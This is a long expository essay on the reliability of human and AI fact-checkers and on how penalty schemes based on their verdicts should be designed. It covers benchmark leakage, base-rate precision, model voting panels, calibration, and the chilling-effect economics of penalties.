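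Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, studied the same two outlets during Donald Trump's first presidency. Of 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse, 77.4% also appeared in the *Post*'s database of false and misleading claims. The two rating scales correlated moderately (0.45) across the 109 statements that both outlets had rated. The outlets agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact called "Pants on Fire", but the number of Pinocchios the *Post* gave to "Half True" statements looked close to random.

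Markowitz and colleagues conclude that checkers nearly always agree on whether a statement is true or false, and differ only on how false. Their design slightly overstates this agreement, because the *Post*'s database held only statements that had earned two or more Pinocchios. A statement the *Post* had checked and found acceptable would therefore count as unchecked. The researchers also tested for conflict in two other ways. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated "True" or "Mostly True", only one appeared in the *Post*'s database. The four researchers also checked ten statements themselves without using any fact-checking site, and were unanimous on eight. On the other two, one researcher suspected that the statement was false but thought the evidence too ambiguous to say so.

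Whether a claim can be judged true or false also depends on its topic. Marietta and colleagues (2015) compared how three fact-checking outlets handled claims about climate change, racism and the national debt. The outlets agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had examined racism. The existence of climate change is a question of measurement, but how much harm a debt will do is partly a forecast, and how much can be explained by racism depends on what a person counts as racism.

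The largest of these comparisons gives the most cheerful result. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, collected 22,349 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact published between January 2016 and August 2022, and used software to find claims that both had checked. It found 749, of which 521 (69.6%) had identical ratings. The researchers then read the 228 mismatches to see what had caused them:

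| Reason for the different rating | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has finer categories, such as "Miscaptioned" or "Scam" | 98 |
| The outlets focused on different parts of the statement | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes checked too early to tell, and PolitiFact later found the claim false | 13 |
| The outlets contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction concerned a column in which Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and PolitiFact took it to mean any American, so they disagreed over whether Carson had said what a viral post attributed to him.

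Lim found weak agreement between PolitiFact and the *Post*, while Lee and colleagues found almost complete agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact, yet their raw numbers are close. When Lim's draft split the rating scales in half, 80% of the statements fell on the same side for both outlets. When Lee and colleagues merged "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False", 74.2% of their claims matched. The two groupings are not identical, but these figures give no reason to think that Snopes and PolitiFact agreed more often than PolitiFact and the *Post*. Lee and colleagues then set aside every mismatch that could be explained by something other than real disagreement, while Lim counted the ratings as published. Lim also used only candidates' statements during campaigns, when politicians choose their words carefully, whereas Snopes also checks rumours, scams and miscaptioned photographs,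 which are easier to settle.

Lee and colleagues have the better answer on whether fact-checkers contradict each other, but the published ratings matter more to someone who faces a penalty, because the penalty depends on the rating and not the explanation. In one of the 59 differences in focus, Snopes gave a "False" rating to a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022. PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because Congress had increased the budgets for members' offices. Both knew that salaries had not changed since 2009. Under Facebook's rules at the time of Stossel's suit, repeated "False" ratings could end a page's income, while a milder rating only cut the post's reach, so the speaker's income would have depended on which outlet checked the claim first.

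Most claims checked by one fact-checking organization are not checked by another. Snopes and PolitiFact overlapped on about 6.5% of their articles, and when Markowitz and colleagues drew 100 PolitiFact checks at random, Snopes had covered eight of the statements and FactCheck.org had covered 21. A scheme that requires two independent verdicts before a penalty will have to pay for the second one.

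In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem of overlap by having three professional fact-checkers research the same 207 news articles. The researchers also asked 1,128 Americans to rate the headlines and opening lines. The average rating of a small, politically balanced group matched the professionals' average about as well as the professionals matched one another. But the professionals were far from unanimous. Claims on which careful, informed checkers give different verdicts are borderline, and an AI that agrees with one checker on such a claim will disagree with another, however much the model improves.

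### One misleading statement on six scales

Many borderline claims are literally accurate but misleading. Trump said "I've won awards on environmental protection". PolitiFact called it "Half True", because Trump had once won a personal award for giving away land in New York State that never became a golf course. The *Post* gave it four Pinocchios, its worst rating.

A simpler, invented case shows the differences between scales more clearly. A town council candidate posts that murders in the town doubled last year, and they did, from one to two. The table gives the verdict that best fits each outlet's own definitions and the consequences that would follow.

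| Scale | Verdict that fits | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | "Half True", for a key omission; perhaps "Mostly False" | Nothing by itself |
| *The Washington Post* | One Pinocchio, for an omission without an outright falsehood; perhaps more | Nothing by itself |
| Australian Associated Press | "Misleading" | Nothing by itself |
| Facebook, 2020 | "Missing Context" | Possibly less reach, as with Stossel's first video |
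| Objection | "True" on the words; "false" if the models judge the impression | Nothing, or a lower Honor Index |
| X | A note, if raters approve it | The post earns no revenue |

No checker would dispute the numbers. The outcome for the candidate depends on whether the scheme judges the sentence itself or the impression it leaves, and few schemes tell speakers which one they judge. Objection's verdict on CNN's phrase "horse dewormer" had the same problem.

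Defamation law sometimes covers the impression a statement gives. The Supreme Court noted in *Milkovich* that a speaker who gives incomplete facts may still imply a false one. A scheme's designer can use the same idea if the implied claim is definite enough to write down. To test this, two people should separately write one sentence stating what the post leads a reader to believe. If both write "the police chief hid the second murder", the scheme can check that claim. For the council candidate, one might write "the town is now dangerous" and the other "the mayor is to blame". If they can't agree on what the post implies, the scheme shouldn't penalize anyone for the implication.

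### California's experiment with scientific consensus

A scheme can try to avoid these arguments by adopting the experts' view as its standard. California did so for doctors with Assembly Bill 2098, which took effect on January 1, 2023. Under the law, a doctor who gave a patient "misinformation" about Covid-19 committed unprofessional conduct, for which the state's medical boards could discipline them. The law defined misinformation as false information "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care".

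Within a month a federal judge blocked enforcement of the law against a group of doctors who had sued. In *Høeg v. Newsom* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found the definition too vague for a doctor to know what it prohibited. The judge asked who decides that a consensus exists, whether it must exist among practising doctors, researchers or health officials, and whether it must hold in California or the whole world. The judge also asked how large a majority makes a consensus, how recent it must be, and where a doctor should look it up. Courts had been inconsistent too, finding consensus in earlier cases in the positions of professional bodies, federal agencies' guidance, single studies and the state of California's own documents.

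The state replied that some consensus is clear, for example that a virus causes measles. The judge accepted that such facts exist but noted that the law dealt only with Covid-19, on which scientists had changed their minds repeatedly within a few years. The judge also could not work out how the phrase about the standard of care fitted the rest of the sentence. The state's lawyers argued that it added a separate requirement, and another federal court had already accepted that reading.

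The appeal courts never settled the disagreement. Lawmakers added a repeal to a medical regulation bill and passed it in September 2023, as Reason's *California Quietly Repeals Restrictions on Doctors' COVID-19 Advice* reported. The repeal took effect on January 1, 2024. In *McDonald v. Lawson* (2024), the Ninth Circuit then ordered the dismissal of two other challenges because the law had been repealed.

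KFF Health News' *California's Covid Misinformation Law Is Entangled in Lawsuits, Conflicting Rulings* cites an investigation which found that only about 3% of nearly 90,000 complaints over a decade had led California's boards to discipline a doctor. Even so, two of the doctors who sued over the law said it would change what they told patients. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful or true speech because they fear a penalty or the cost of defending themselves.

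An AI fact-checker doesn't remove the vagueness. To decide whether a doctor's advice contradicts the consensus, a model still has to answer the judge's questions, and its answers will depend on which pages its search returns. Nobody will see those answers, and they may differ from one run to the next. A rule could instead name a document and a date, such as "the federal vaccination guidance in force on the day of the appointment". Doctors could then look up the standard, but the rule would punish departures from official guidance, including those that turn out to be right. A hospital may have good reasons to want its staff to follow a protocol, but it should call the offence a breach of protocol, because departing from guidance doesn't mean the doctor said anything false.

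### Claims whose status changes

The claim that Covid-19 came from a laboratory is the best-known example of a claim that gained credibility after platforms had begun to punish it. In February 2021 Facebook announced that it would remove posts claiming that the virus was man-made. It stopped removing them in late May, the same week that President Biden told US intelligence agencies to look at the virus's origin again. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, while other agencies leaned towards a natural origin.

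Between February and May 2021, nobody proved the claim that the virus was man-made, but officials and scientists came to acknowledge that the question was open. Facebook had wrongly applied a rule for false claims to an unproven one. The wording also caused trouble, because a natural virus can escape from a laboratory. A moderator or a model could easily mistake a post suggesting an escape for a claim that the virus was manufactured.

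A claim that cannot be judged at first can also become checkable later. After the rapper DMX suffered a heart attack in April 2021, a rumour spread that it had followed a Covid-19 vaccination. Lee and colleagues recount that Snopes rated the rumour "Unproven" on April 9, and PolitiFact rated it "False" three days later. Both ratings were right when published. A scheme without a "cannot tell" label might have penalized people on April 9 over a claim that could not yet be judged true or false.

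A designer can limit the damage by separating "no evidence for this" from "the evidence contradicts this" and attaching penalties only to the second. Every verdict also needs a date, because people who repeated a rumour before anyone had evidence against it have a much better excuse than people who repeated it afterwards. Software can compare the dates. When a verdict changes, the scheme's operators have to find everyone they penalized under the old one. Objection's promise of a permanent public record would have made that harder, because a reader could find the old verdict long after the evidence had changed.

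### A sorting rule

A person should sort claims before any model judges them, or at least before a penalty can follow. That person should first ask what evidence would prove the claim false. If nobody can name any, the scheme should exempt the claim. This exempts insults, jokes, predictions, value judgments and most remarks about other people's motives, including Collins's phrase about Sackler. KISO's guideline already excludes several of these. The scheme should also exempt claims whose evidence it cannot access, such as those that rest on confidential sources, because a model that finds no evidence may conclude that none exists.

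If the evidence exists and the scheme can get it, two people should check the claim separately, each working from the speaker's own words. The claim is fit for a verdict, and so possibly for a penalty, only if both conclude that the evidence contradicts it. Candace Owens's claim that Brigitte Macron is a man is one such claim. Another is the clay-bed advertiser's claim that South Korea leads the world in tuberculosis, which anyone can compare with published figures.

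Claims that fall in between should only have context added. These include the council candidate's claim about murders, CNN's use of "horse dewormer", Stossel's argument about the main cause of the fires, and the DMX rumour on the day Snopes checked it. A note can give the numbers or the missing fact and let readers make up their own minds. Nobody should lose income or standing because of a note, so X's 2023 rule, which treats every kind of correction alike, is too broad.

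Politicians can learn to stay in the middle group by choosing words that are never quite false, and Lim suspected that some already do. A scheme that follows the rule will let them keep their income while it punishes less skilled speakers who say the same thing outright. But if a scheme instead penalizes claims on which professional fact-checkers disagree, the penalty depends largely on which checker or model happens to judge the claim.

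## Measuring how often the AI verdict is right

An AI checker will sometimes be wrong even about claims that are fit for a verdict, and a designer needs to know how often before anyone loses money because of an error. Researchers usually estimate the error rate by comparing the AI's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the largest study of AI fact-checking in everyday use. It covers 1,671,841 requests in English, made from February to September 2025, in which X users asked the chatbots Grok or Perplexity to check a post. The two chatbots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6% of those posts, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so at least one of them was wrong.

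The researchers also compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. An AI that agreed with them 64% of the time would therefore be doing about as well as another human, and the two chatbots fell six to ten points short of that.

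Grok agreed with the fact-checkers more often when the researchers used its API, the interface through which programmers send questions to a model. Its agreement with them no longer differed significantly from their agreement with one another. People asking Grok on X were therefore getting worse answers than the company's technology could give. But the API does not always give better answers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported in August 2026 that several chatbots had repeated misinformation about wars and AI-generated images, in some cases after Full Fact had already published a correction. It had questioned Gemini through the API. After Full Fact contacted Google, the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. A designer should test the exact version that will issue the verdicts, with the same search tool and instructions, and test it again whenever the provider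 updates the model.

### Tests that contain the answer

In 2023, PolitiFact tested ChatGPT on 40 of its own fact-checks, and ChatGPT gave the same rating half the time (Abels 2023, *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*). DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version of this test in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They used 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale between 2007 and October 2024. They asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, dating from 2024 and early 2025, to predict each rating.

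The researchers scored the models using F1, averaged across the six labels. For each label, F1 combines precision with recall (the share of claims deserving that label that received it), and it is high only if both are high. Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but made Google's models slightly worse, apparently because they rarely found useful sources.

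The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes the gain as evidence that models need access to good information more than they need better reasoning. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. The summary of the claim being tested was among the top three results 96% of the time, so the models could usually read the answer they were supposed to predict.

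The experiment shows that software can recognise a previously checked claim and return the earlier verdict, which is what a search for repeated falsehoods under South Korea's surcharge rule would need. It doesn't show that a model can weigh evidence about a new claim, and DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news. A better test of reasoning would remove the verdict and the article's conclusion from each summary and measure how far the score falls.

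Web search can leak the answer in the same way. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers, so some of its gain came from finding the published verdict. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a Japanese test that reduces this problem by allowing evidence only from a list of accountable sources and excluding two fact-checking sites. The test also ties each label to a date.

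Testing models only on new claims does not fully prevent them from answering from memory. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims from the last quarter of 2025, after the models' training data ended, and found that the models could still answer some of them from memory. A new post can be about an old fact, as when somebody misdescribes a historical event or a long-standing policy.

Evidence published after a claim also inflates test scores. A scheme has to judge a post by what is known that day, but a test run a year later may give the model articles published since. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, worked out publication dates for the evidence in AVeriTeC, a public set of real claims with human labels. Accuracy was 78.2% with only the evidence that existed when the claim was made, and 84.4% when the model could also see later evidence. They attribute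 about half of that gap to hindsight and the rest to the model having less evidence under the date limit. On a second set of claims the gap almost vanished, because few of the sources appeared after the claims.

Lu and Setiawan also tested what the model had memorised. They gave Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, the AVeriTeC claims without evidence, first intact and then with the names of people, places and organisations hidden. Hiding the names cut the share of true claims it recognised from 42% to 13%. Part of that drop isn't due to memory, because a claim such as "Russia has developed a new vaccine" means little to any checker without the word "Russia". Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, about what a checker would score by calling every claim false (67.9%). A designer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the much larger drop in recognising true claims.

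### What models of 2026 can do

Newer models are much better at finding facts in the news. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over 14 days (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*). The questions came from each day's BBC reporting in six languages, and the chatbots could search the web. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. The best systems in earlier tests of this kind had reached roughly 70% to 80%. In the 2026 test, the leading systems' accuracy fell 11% to 13% when they had to answer without a list of options. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, which may have helped it a little.

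Fact-checking is harder than answering a well-formed question because it starts from an assertion that may be false. Suzgun and colleagues tested something closer to fact-checking by changing a detail in some questions so that they assumed something untrue. Accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. The model that spotted false assumptions most often, at 80%, ranked second in accuracy, behind one that spotted 59% but searched better. A designer choosing a model to judge claims should look at how often it notices false premises, because the model with the highest general accuracy may not be the one that notices them most often.

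In more than 70% of the errors, the chatbot found the wrong source or none at all. When it found the right source, it nearly always extracted the right answer. The BBC is easy for software to find, so results on a local council's accounts or a small newspaper's report would probably be worse.

Other tests from 2026 give very different pictures:

| Test | What the testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
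| NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) | Tried 11 chatbots in January on 10 false claims then in the news | They repeated the claims more than 28% of the time |
| Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) | Reported a test by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions | Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error |
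| Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* | Asked 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia | The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and did better than search engines |

These results are compatible because each test counted something different. An answer of several paragraphs can contain one error and still reach the right conclusion, and a chatbot can repeat a false story without being asked to judge it. None of the three tests measured how often an AI calls a true statement false, the error that costs an innocent speaker money.

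A right verdict can also come with poor reasons. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from October 22, 2026, on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, when given a source, added claims it didn't support in 6.5% to 19.2% of cases. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared models with human checkers on scientific claims, and only 19% of GPT-5's lines of reasoning and 12% of Claude Opus 4.7's matched the human ones. However, over 80% of each model's reasoning either matched the humans' or had relevant and sufficient support of its own. Different reasoning for the same verdict is acceptable if the evidence supports it, but an invented detail is more serious because the accused speaker has to answer the written reasons.

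### Breaking news

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport reached 6.8 million views on X. The poster said it showed Tel Aviv's airport and challenged doubters to ask Grok. Users asked 353 times and Grok answered 312 times, according to *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, an analysis by the disinformation research group DFRLab. Some answers confirmed the damage and others denied it, occasionally within the same minute, and a few placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Of the answers given before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% confirmed damage at the Tel Aviv airport.

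A penalty that followed automatically from one of those answers would have depended on the minute the software ran. A test that asks each question once can't detect this. The designer should submit the same claim many times, with small changes in wording, and count how often the verdict changes.

Grok's answers improved after the note appeared, and Grok cited the note 67 times to say that the video was fake. Only people could write notes at the time, but Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer runs on Grok models. If Grok cites a Community Writer note today, one Grok model may be relying on another, and the volunteers who rated the note may be the only independent check.

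True reports can also mislead a model. A second fake video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, and Grok called it real in several answers because CBS News, CNN and other outlets had reported Iranian strikes on the city. Those reports were not about the video. Grok did much better on a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently said that it could not verify the claim.

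Grok 4's score on the BBC questions suggests that search has improved since then. But a BBC article existed for every one of those questions, whereas nobody has written anything about a fake video in its first hour. In 2026 Indicator still advised against trusting Grok's answer on a single fast-moving story or piece of conflict footage, though it accepted that Grok's answers may be right more often than wrong overall. That advice is reasonable for readers, and a scheme that imposes penalties should be at least as careful.

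### How AI-written notes perform

Community Notes offers the best evidence from real use, because volunteers rate AI-written and human-written notes in the same way. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, examined 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed 18.0% of them to the public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Most notes of both kinds never received the ratings needed for a decision. Among those that did, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful and 68.5% of the human ones.

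Li and Bakker's field study, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026, found the opposite on the first measure. X showed 13.07% of their AI writer's notes and 18.02% of the human notes on the same posts. The AI's rate was lower mainly because its notes tended to come later. The AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so where a post had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first and had longer to collect ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21, against 0.18 for the human notes.

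Purnell's comparison probably overstates how well the AI writers do, because the posts they annotate come from feeds that users have already asked about, while people also write notes on obscure posts that few volunteers ever see. Li and Bakker's second comparison is fairer, and it shows a modest lead for the AI writer. The lead was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and X's penalty for undisclosed war footage relies on notes of that kind.

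Neither study measured truth directly, but Purnell's data includes the reasons raters gave for marking a note unhelpful. They chose "incorrect" in 31.9% of these cases for AI notes and 31.6% for human notes, which is about 10% of all ratings of AI notes and 11% of all ratings of human notes. Raters did find the AI notes less biased and less speculative than the human ones. Their most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need a note.

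Raters can be wrong too, so the best evidence would come from experts checking the notes. Laprevotte mentions a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on Covid-19 vaccines accurate, but people wrote those notes, before X allowed AI writers. The figure may not carry over to AI-written notes on a war or an election.

Success rates also vary widely between AI accounts, so a single figure for "AI notes" can mislead. Raters judged more than 86% of decided notes helpful for each of the seven busiest AI writers, but only 31.6% for another AI writer. Some writers also improve their record by withdrawing notes. The Community Writer checks its ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it means few of its bad notes last long enough for raters to reject them formally. An institution that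 buys a checking service because of its success rate should ask what happened to the verdicts the service withdrew.

### Most accusations can be wrong even if most verdicts are right

The errors that matter most for a penalty are true claims marked false. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had rated. At the chosen cut-off, the model caught 92.3% of the claims that PolitiFact had called false or mostly false, but it recognised only 52.2% of those PolitiFact had called true or mostly true and marked the rest as misleading.

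The model was still right on about 89% of the claims overall, because 1,958 of them were false or mostly false and only 201 were true or mostly true. Marking every claim false would have given 91% accuracy.

On a real platform, most posts are true. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 posts and 2% are false, which makes 20,000 false posts and 980,000 true ones. If the checker is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it marks 19,000 of the false posts as false, but it also marks 49,000 of the true posts (5% of 980,000) as false. Only about 28% of the 68,000 posts it marks as false are actually false.

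The general formula is

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate, r is the share of false posts that the checker catches, and f is the share of true posts that it wrongly marks false. Because (1 − b) is so large here, f matters far more than r:

| Checker | False posts marked false | True posts marked false | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 95% of false posts and 95% of true ones | 19,000 | 49,000 | 28% |
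| Right on 95% of false posts and 99% of true ones | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
| Right on 95% of false posts and 99.9% of true ones | 19,000 | 980 | 95% |

Even when a checker is right on 99% of true posts, one in three of its accusations is wrong. To bring that down to one in twenty, it has to be right on about 99.9% of true posts.

A platform can also raise the base rate by checking only posts that users have reported. If 30% of those are false, the first checker's precision rises from 28% to 89%. The real gain will be smaller, because true posts that get reported are often surprising or badly worded, and a model gets more of them wrong. PolitiFact's true claims are similar, which partly explains GPT-5.4 mini's poor result on them.

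Once a scheme is running, wrong accusations are fairly easy to find. The operator can draw a few hundred marked posts at random each month, have people check them without seeing the AI's reasons, and count how many are true. Missed falsehoods are much harder to count. In the first example, the checker misses 1,000 false posts among the 932,000 it doesn't mark, so a random sample of 1,000 unmarked posts would contain about one of them. Operators will usually know their precision much better than their number of misses, and should say so when they publish results.

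### Asking several models at once

A vote like Objection's helps most when the models err independently. If five such models are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. All five are right on 32.8% of claims, exactly four on 41.0% and exactly three on 20.5%.

If the models always make the same mistakes, however, the panel of five is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single model. Real panels fall somewhere in between. Suppose the decisive document is missing on one claim in ten and all five models get those claims wrong. If each model is still right 80% of the time overall and their other errors are independent, the majority is right 89% of the time.

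The voting rule matters as much as the number of models. For the same million posts, with five independent models that are each right 80% of the time:

| Rule for marking a post false | False posts marked false | True posts marked false | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model says so | 16,000 | 196,000 | 8% |
| At least three of five say so | 18,842 | 56,762 | 25% |
| All five say so | 6,554 | 314 | 95% |

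A panel that flags a post only when all five models call it false misses two thirds of the false posts but rarely flags a true one, which is a good trade-off when a verdict carries a penalty. But this advantage depends on the models rarely making the same mistake. If a widely copied error misleads all five on just 1% of the true posts, the panel wrongly flags about 10,000 posts, and its precision drops below 40%.

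Designers can measure how independent their models' errors are. If two models are each wrong on 20% of test claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4% of the claims. If both are wrong on the same 15%, most of their errors are shared. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots searching the same web about the same events used quite different sources, so a panel whose members each do their own search should make fewer shared errors than one that reads a single file. Their errors may still not be independent, because one false story can reach all of those sources.

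### Agreement is not the same as truth

Most of these figures compare AI verdicts with human ones, so they measure accuracy only if the human verdicts are right. When a fact-checker makes a mistake, the test counts the same mistake by a model as correct and the right answer as an error. This matters more as AI checkers improve, because a test based on agreement can't show that a model is more accurate than the people who wrote the answers.

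One remedy is to separate the claims on which several human checkers agreed from those on which they split. Any penalty scheme should require at least a high score on the first group. A score on the second group is weak evidence of accuracy, and the right answer there will often be that the AI can't tell. Another remedy is to use claims that a record has since settled, such as an election result, a court judgment or a company's audited accounts. The tester should give the model only the evidence available when the speaker made the claim, then record both whether the verdict was right and whether that evidence justified it, since a verdict can be right by luck.

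### What to report before attaching a penalty

A test should report false alarms and misses separately. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) illustrates why with a related task, deciding whether content is harmful. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content. Another, OLMo-2-7B, wrongly flagged only 10% but missed 54% of harmful content. An operator who saw only their overall accuracy, 54% and 68%, could not tell that the first would punish nearly everybody and the second would let more than half of offenders go.

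The test should then break down the errors by topic and language. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, accuracy averaged 79% on Hindi questions and 89% to 91% on questions in the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and so missed details that only the local reports contained. A single accuracy figure for all languages would hide the fact that Hindi speakers were being wrongly penalized more often.

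Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. That alone doesn't show bias, since professional fact-checkers and balanced groups of ordinary people reach the same result, and one side may post more false claims. To detect bias, one would compare the share of each side's true posts that the checker marks false. If it is 1% for one party and 3% for the other, the checker treats them unequally, regardless of how often each party posts false claims.

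Any scheme that uses a model's confidence also needs evidence that the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. All six general-purpose models in Hu's test were overconfident. Rescaling each model's confidence by a single number reduced its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdict. But average calibration can also hide large differences between types of content. Llama-3.1-8B was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful content and badly calibrated on harmless content, where it was usually wrong but highly confident. Penalizing people only when that model was very confident would have done little to protect harmless speakers.

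Finally, the test should report both the share of claims on which the AI abstains and its error rate on the rest, because a model can look excellent by answering only easy questions. Hu found that if people review the half of the cases on which a model is least confident, the error rate on the remaining half falls for every model, but by very different amounts. Existing benchmarks give little information about abstention. DeVerna and colleagues let their models answer "Not Enough Information" but left that label out of the main score, and Lu and Setiawan discarded claims that lacked enough evidence.

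These measurements require many true claims with reliable labels, and most test sets have few. As a statistical rule of thumb, a checker that makes no mistakes on n claims could still have a real error rate as high as 3 divided by n. A perfect score on the 201 true claims in the GPT-5.4 mini test would show only that the error rate was below about 1.5%. To show that a checker wrongly marks fewer than one true claim in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 true claims and no errors. To show an error rate below 1% for each combination of five topics and four languages, a tester needs at least 300 true claims per combination, or 6,000 in all. An operator that can't pay for that should attach penalties only in the topics and languages it has tested.

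## Setting the penalty and the standard of proof

Suppose a small newspaper has a true story about a council contract, and publishing it is worth 500 to the paper. The editor knows that the local fact-checking scheme marks one true story in twenty as false. Publishing makes financial sense only if

V > p × (P + C),

where V is the value of the story to its publisher, p is the chance that the scheme flags it, P is the penalty and C is the cost of defending the story. With a penalty of 20,000 and a defence cost of 2,000, the expected loss is 5% of 22,000, or 1,100, so the editor drops the story. With a penalty of 5,000, the expected loss is 5% of 7,000, or 350, and the story runs. The scheme loses this story at any penalty above 8,000.

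The formula describes the simplest form of the chilling effect. The scheme's operators won't see this effect, because nobody files a complaint about an article that was never published.

Operators can keep the story worth publishing without cutting the penalty. If they demand stronger evidence, so that they flag only 1% of true stories, the expected loss falls to 220 even with the 20,000 penalty. The cost of defence matters even without a penalty. If answering a flag costs 10,000 and operators flag 5% of true stories, the expected loss is 500.

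A liar can do the same calculation. Suppose a lie is also worth 500 and its author wouldn't bother to defend it. The smallest penalty that deters the lie is then 500 divided by the share of lies that the scheme catches:

| Share of lies caught | Penalty needed to deter the lie | Does the editor still publish the true story? |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 530 | Yes |
| 50% | 1,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 5,000 | Yes |
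| 5% | 10,000 | No |

An accurate checker needs only a small penalty. Operators with a poor checker may raise the penalty to make up for the lies they miss, and honest editors then risk a larger penalty when the checker wrongly flags a true story. The table also assumes that lies and true stories pay equally well. If a lie earns its author 5,000 and the scheme catches half of such lies, the penalty has to reach 10,000 to deter them, which is more than the honest editor will risk.

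The editor counts only what the story is worth to the paper. If the story would have led the council to cancel the contract and save 30,000, the town loses sixty times as much as the newspaper when it is dropped. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court borrowed a similar argument from an earlier case about a bookseller. If booksellers can go to prison for selling an obscene book without knowing its contents, they will stock only books that someone has inspected, and customers will lose lawful books along with obscene ones. A penalty is needed because the publisher of a false story doesn't bear all the harm it causes either.

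### Why careful people give up more than the rule requires

Few speakers know their chance of being flagged as precisely as this editor does. Most know roughly that the rule forbids false claims, but can't predict which claims a particular model will flag on a particular day.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out what such uncertainty does to behaviour. Their example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Running more trains or buying cheaper spark arresters raises the risk, x, and L(x) is the expected damage to the neighbours. The railway doesn't know how much risk a court will tolerate, so it can only estimate F(x), the chance that the court will find a given level of risk unlawful. If the court then makes it pay for all the damage, its incentive at the socially best level of risk, x*, is

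(1 − F(x*)) × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*),

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the damage and the chance of liability rise with x. If the result is positive, the railway takes too much risk. If it is negative, the railway is more cautious than society needs it to be.

The first half of the formula is positive because the railway might escape liability altogether, which encourages it to take risks. The second half is subtracted because a little extra caution also lowers the railway's chance of having to pay the whole bill. This second half grows with the penalty for a slight violation. If the railway owed only the damage above what the law allowed, a slight violation would cost it almost nothing, and the incentive to be too cautious would disappear.

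Editors can respond in the same way by softening a story. Suppose a story is worth 2,000, including 300 from naming the councillor who signed the contract. The scheme flags the story 5% of the time with the name and 2% without it. Under a penalty of 20,000, leaving out the name cuts the expected loss from 1,100 to 440. That saves 660, more than the name is worth, so the editor removes a true and useful fact. Under a penalty of 2,000, the saving is only 120, so the editor keeps the name.

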